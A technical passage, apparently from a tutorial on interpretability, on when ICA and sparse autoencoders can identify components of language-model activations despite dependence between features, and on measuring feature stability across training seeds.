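$$x_2 - 0.2x_1 = (C - 0.2P) + e_2 - 0.2e_1 ,$$

and it depends on $x_3$ because the size of the first term depends on $P$. In a linear model with $P$ as the only shared cause, the two would be independent. An analyst who trusts the linear model would conclude that there must be a second shared cause, although none exists.

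The hierarchy does contain independent variables. We can write $C = PB$, where $B$ is 1 with probability 0.2 and independent of $P$. But $P$ and $B$ are multiplied, and ICA, LiNGAM and GIN all assume that hidden variables combine by addition.

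## Choosing a theorem when the components are dependent

Comon's theorem requires fully independent sources, but several other results allow some dependence. The choice among them depends on the kind of dependence. For example, some allow components to share a random strength, and others allow features that often fire together.

### Non-independent component analysis

As in ICA, suppose the whitened activations are $z = Qs$, where $Q$ is an unknown rotation. The components of $s$ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, but may depend on each other. Independence would also require all mixed cumulants to be 0. Cumulants are combinations of moments that equal 0 whenever the variables involved split into two independent groups. For variables with mean 0, the third-order cumulants are the averages $\mathbb{E}(s_is_js_k)$, and if the components are independent, only the skewnesses $\gamma_i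 = \mathbb{E}(s_i^3)$ can be nonzero.

Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, prove that conditions on averages of a single order are enough to identify $Q$. If all the mixed third-order averages vanish and at most one component has zero skewness, the data determine $Q$ up to the order and signs of the components. The proof resembles the one for ICA. The third moment of the projection of $s$ onto a vector $v$ is $\sum_i \gamma_i v_i^3$, and its Hessian with respect to $v$ is diagonal with entries $6\gamma_i v_i$. We can choose $v$ so that these entries all differ, and then the eigenvectors of the same Hessian computed from $z$ are the columns of $Q$.

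The third-order condition allows components that share a random strength. Let $s_i = \tau\eta_i$, where the $\eta_i$ are independent with mean 0 and the positive factor $\tau$ is independent of them. The $s_i$ are dependent, but $\mathbb{E}(s_i^2s_j) = \mathbb{E}(\tau^3)\,\mathbb{E}(\eta_i^2)\,\mathbb{E}(\eta_j) = 0$, so the condition holds. It also suits sparse features, which are strongly skewed.

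Symmetric components have no skewness, so for these Mesters and Zwiernik use the fourth order. They allow $\mathbb{E}(s_i^2s_j^2)$ to take any value, but every average in which some component appears an odd number of times must vanish. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\left(|z|^2 zz^\top\right) = Q\,\mathrm{diag}(b_1,\dots,b_d)\,Q^\top, \qquad b_j = \sum_i \mathbb{E}(s_i^2s_j^2),$$

so the eigenvectors of a matrix that we can compute from the data give $Q$ if the $b_j$ all differ. For Gaussian entries with a shared factor, all the $b_j$ are equal and no direction stands out. The condition is also awkward for sparse features. If the components are independent, $b_j$ equals the excess kurtosis of component $j$ plus $d + 2$, so two on/off features with the same frequency have the same $b_j$.

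*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that independence can be relaxed as far as pairwise mean independence. Under this condition, knowing $s_j$ may change the spread of $s_i$ but not its mean, so $\mathbb{E}(s_i \mid s_j) = 0$ for every pair. The mixing matrix is still identifiable for sufficiently general sources, but dropping the condition for even one ordered pair makes it generically unidentifiable from any single order of cumulants.

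"Sufficiently general" is a stronger requirement here than non-Gaussianity. Sources meet it if at most one has zero skewness, or if all their excess kurtoses differ. Ribot and colleagues use a uniform distribution on a square to show that non-Gaussianity is not enough. The square's two coordinates are independent and non-Gaussian, but after a 45-degree rotation the new coordinates are also pairwise mean independent. Requiring full independence would rule out the rotated coordinates, because they are dependent.

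This relaxation helps very little for on/off features. Two variables that each take only two values are independent whenever they are uncorrelated, so pairwise mean independence allows dependence only among three or more features. None of these results apply to a parent and child feature with a correlation of 0.45, as in the previous section.

### Components with correlations

If the sources are correlated, whitening no longer reduces the problem to a rotation. Sasaki and colleagues therefore estimate the whole unmixing matrix together with a matrix of dependencies $m_{ij}$. Their approximate density for the sources is

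$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i m_{ii}|s_i| - \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}|s_i - s_j|\Big), \qquad m_{ii} > 0,\; m_{ij}\ge 0 .$$

When every $m_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ is 0, the sources are independent Laplace variables. A positive $m_{ij}$ makes similar values of $s_i$ and $s_j$ more likely. The normalizing constant is intractable, so they fit the density by score matching, which doesn't require it. Their evidence that modeling the dependence helps identify the components comes from simulations.

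The density is a poor match for sparse features in two ways. Reversing all the signs of $s$ leaves it unchanged, so it has no skewness. Its correlations are also all zero or positive, so it can't represent three mutually exclusive features, which are negatively correlated with each other. Flipping the sign of one feature reverses two of the three correlations, so at least one is always negative. Separately, 768 components require estimating 295,296 dependency parameters.

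### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The sparse-dictionary model represents each activation as $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$, with at most $k$ features active on any token. It does not assume that the activities $f_i$ are independent. Two other assumptions make the directions $d_i$ unique when there is no noise.

One is that any $2k$ directions are linearly independent. If two codes with at most $k$ active features produced the same $x$, their difference would combine at most $2k$ directions into zero, so the codes must be equal. Nobody can check every set of $2k$ directions, but the condition holds if

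$$(2k-1)\,\mu < 1,$$

where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two directions. This is what it means for directions to be incoherent. The bound is very conservative. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is about 0.21, so it guarantees uniqueness only up to $k = 2$, whereas SAEs often use 50 or more active features. Random directions do satisfy the underlying condition up to $k = 384$, but with noise, being barely independent is not enough.

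The other premise is that features occur in varied combinations. Tokens with the same $k$ active features lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, which we can recognize once there are more than $k$ such tokens with varied feature strengths. If two of these combinations share exactly one feature, their subspaces intersect only along that feature's direction. Features can therefore co-occur often and still be identifiable, as long as each also appears with other features.

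Two features that always fire together violate this premise. Let their directions be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and their strengths $a$ and $b$, so that $x = (a, b)$. The same activation is also

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2},$$

so the two diagonal directions reconstruct every token just as well, again with at most two active features. (An SAE needs an additional latent for negative values of $a - b$.) The data determine the plane but not the directions within it.

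A penalty on total activity may pick the wrong pair of directions. The total is $a + b$ for the true directions and $\sqrt2\max(a,b)$ for the diagonals. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, these totals average 1 and 0.94, so the penalty favors the diagonals. If they are independent and exponential with mean 1, the averages are 2 and 2.12, so it favors the true directions. Tokens on which only one feature fires would show which pair is correct, because they need one active latent in the true dictionary and two in the diagonal one. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and not both Gaussian, running ICA on only the tokens where both features fire would also recover the true directions.

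Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested what happens when the directions are not linearly independent. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, confined 20 of them to a single plane, and activated eight at a time. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly.

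### Matching the premises to the activations

Components may also be dependent only within groups, such as a parent feature and its children, while the groups are independent of each other. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) studies this case. Independence between groups can at best determine each group's subspace, because any invertible mixing within a group leaves the groups independent. Finding the individual directions within a subspace requires further conditions.

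Leemann and colleagues assume nothing about the components' distribution. They prove that one can recover even dependent or Gaussian components if a small change in each component affects different pixels of an image and the encoder ignores changes that no component could cause. A weaker version of the first condition requires only that the effects be orthogonal. The approach is harder to apply to text, where changing the language or the tone can alter every word.

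The table lists checks for each kind of dependence. Directions from SAEs or supervised probes are useful for checking correlations, because ICA's whitening step removes any correlation between its components.

| Dependence | Result to consider | Check on held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared random strength | Third- or fourth-order conditions (Mesters and Zwiernik) | Mixed third-order averages are near 0 and skewnesses are not, or the $b_j$ are well separated |
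| One component predicts another's spread but not its mean | Pairwise mean independence (Ribot and colleagues) | The average of $s_i$ is the same in every bin of $s_j$ |
| Positive correlations, symmetric heavy tails | Joint estimation of components and dependencies (Sasaki and colleagues) | Skewness is small, and no three components are all negatively correlated |
| Features that often fire together, but not always | Sparse-dictionary uniqueness | Each feature also fires without the other, and no two directions are close |
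| Dependence only within groups | Partitioned ICA (Garrote-López and Stephenson) | Squared scores are uncorrelated between groups, so $\mathbb{E}(s_i^2s_j^2)$ is near $\mathbb{E}(s_i^2)\,\mathbb{E}(s_j^2) = 1$ |

These checks can refute a premise but not prove it, and they need many tokens. For an on/off feature $s_j$ active on 0.1% of a million tokens, the standard error of $\mathbb{E}(s_is_j^2)$ is about 0.03 if the components are independent. That is small compared with the feature's skewness of 31.6, but a feature ten times rarer would be active on only 100 tokens.

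### Agreement between separately trained models

Other theorems concern whether two training runs produce the same activations. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls this statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability means that the activations also match the hidden variables that generated the data.

Roeder and colleagues showed in 2021 that if two language models make identical predictions, their final vectors agree up to one fixed linear map. Let $\eta(x)$ be the first model's final vector, which the output layer multiplies by a weight vector $t(y)$ for each possible next token $y$. The difference between the log probabilities of $y$ and a reference token $y_0$ is $\eta(x)\cdot(t(y) - t(y_0))$. Identical predictions make these differences equal in the two models for every $y$. Stacking enough of these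 equations gives $T\eta(x) = T'\eta'(x)$, where $\eta'(x)$ is the second model's final vector and the matrices $T$ and $T'$ are invertible, so $\eta(x) = T^{-1}T'\eta'(x)$.

Nelson and colleagues extend this to intermediate layers. Let $f$ compute the activations at some layer and let $g$ turn them into the model's output. They assume that both models minimize the expected loss exactly, that this determines the output, and that $g$ is smooth, invertible and nearly distance-preserving. More precisely, for nearby points, $g$ may stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$. There is then a rigid transformation $h$ (a combination of rotation, reflection and translation) such that

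$$\|f(x) - h(f'(x))\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta ,$$

for essentially every input $x$, with constants $c$ and $\Delta$ that don't depend on the model. To prove this, they connect the two layers through the shared output. The map $g^{-1}\circ g'$ takes one model's activations to the other's and nearly preserves distances. Since a map that preserves distances exactly is rigid, this one must be close to rigid.

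The bound loosens quickly as $L$ grows, and the square root is already 0.46 at $L = 0.1$. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about $g$ is hard to test. There is some reason to doubt it for transformers, because the final normalization removes a vector's length. Two residual stream vectors that differ only in length just before that step give the same prediction, so $g$ is not invertible there.

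By a second theorem, whitening and ICA reduce the remaining ambiguity to the order and signs of the components, with an error proportional to $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small. The components don't have to be independent for two models to agree in this way. ICA finds the same components before and after a rotation, as the section on rotations showed, so two models with matching activations should give matching components whenever the best ICA solution is unique.

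In the experiments, ICA resolved much of the ambiguity in some models, but considerably less in the one pair of language models. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M and expressed the average error as a share of the diameter of the activation space. The error was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rigid transformation and 0.131 after the best linear one. ICA, which doesn't use the pairing between the models' activations, gave 0.202, closing 25% of the gap between reordering and the best rigid transformation. It closed 40% of the gap for a pair of ResNet-18 image classifiers and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input.

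Recovering the true sources requires stronger assumptions. The sources must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the model must reconstruct its input perfectly. The process that turns the sources into data must also be smooth, invertible and nearly distance-preserving. A language model predicts the next token rather than reconstructing its input, so a theorem with these assumptions doesn't cover it.

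ICA does well on data whose true factors are known. On four image datasets, applying it to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average modularity score, which measures whether each component encodes only one factor, from 0.39 to 0.65. The best specialized model scored 0.59. In a model of cell images, ICA also helped a classifier detect whether researchers had altered a particular gene. For the gene EIF3H, the score (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.724 after whitening, 0.725 after an additional random rotation and 0.749 after ICA. A rotation adds no information, but it can change the score because the classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time.

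### Measuring agreement over seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if some decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. By this measure, 52.2% of the features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Other SAE types gave different results on the same layer:

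| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient in that it allows matches between directions up to 46 degrees apart, but it is far above the 0.14 or so expected for the best match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. More training didn't eliminate the unstable features, whose share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. All the runs used the same activations in the same order, so the results measure only sensitivity to initialization. New data could lower the agreement further.

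Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. The subspace spanned by the unstable features was more reproducible than their individual directions. However, its effective dimension was about 60% of the full space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of evenly spread directions. Any claim that a subspace is reproducible should be checked against a random subspace of the same effective dimension.

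The following check works for both ICA and SAEs.

1. Fit the method several times on the same documents with different seeds, then on separate sets of documents. The first comparison shows the effect of the search and the second adds the effect of sampling.
2. Compute every component's scores on the same held-out tokens. Pair the components of two fits one to one so that the total absolute correlation between their scores is as high as possible. SAE studies usually compare decoder directions instead, but scores also work for two separately trained models, whose coordinates don't correspond.
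3. For each component, report the share of refits in which its match exceeds a threshold, and give results for at least two thresholds, such as 0.7 and 0.9. Include the model, layer, dictionary size, number of refits and the agreement between random rotations.
4. If several components fail to match, compare the subspaces they span. A stable subspace with unstable axes suggests that the data don't determine the individual directions.
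5. If possible, repeat the check on a retrained copy of the model and on a copy with random weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the random-weights control on GPT-2. The share of stable features fell sharply in the random network, so checking reproducibility can reveal a problem that automatic explanation scores miss.

### Why stable components may still be wrong

A method can give the same wrong answer on every run. PCA, for example, returns the same directions each time when the variances differ, even if the directions of the true sources aren't perpendicular. The ReLU SAEs in the table were the most stable, but they also explained the least variance.

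A wrong answer can pass other checks too. In the parent-and-child example from the previous section, ICA returned the child $C$ and the remainder $P - C$. These components have skewnesses of about 22 and 11, and their mixed third-order averages are below 0.1 in magnitude. They therefore very nearly satisfy the third-order condition of Mesters and Zwiernik, and ICA should find them again with new seeds, new documents and even a retrained model. But if the network computes the parent and then uses it to compute the child, no component represents the parent, and the components don't show that the child is computed from it.

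Agreement between models has the same limitation. Two models trained on the same text with the same optimizer may both develop a massive activation on the first token, and ICA could recover that activation as a component in both.

To test for recovery, an analyst needs sources whose true values are known. The analyst can add artificial features to the saved activations, choosing their directions, frequencies and dependence, and then rerun the whole procedure. If the procedure splits an artificial parent into $C$ and $P - C$, it may have split real parents the same way. The analyst can also vary one property of the text while holding the others fixed and check that only the corresponding component changes.
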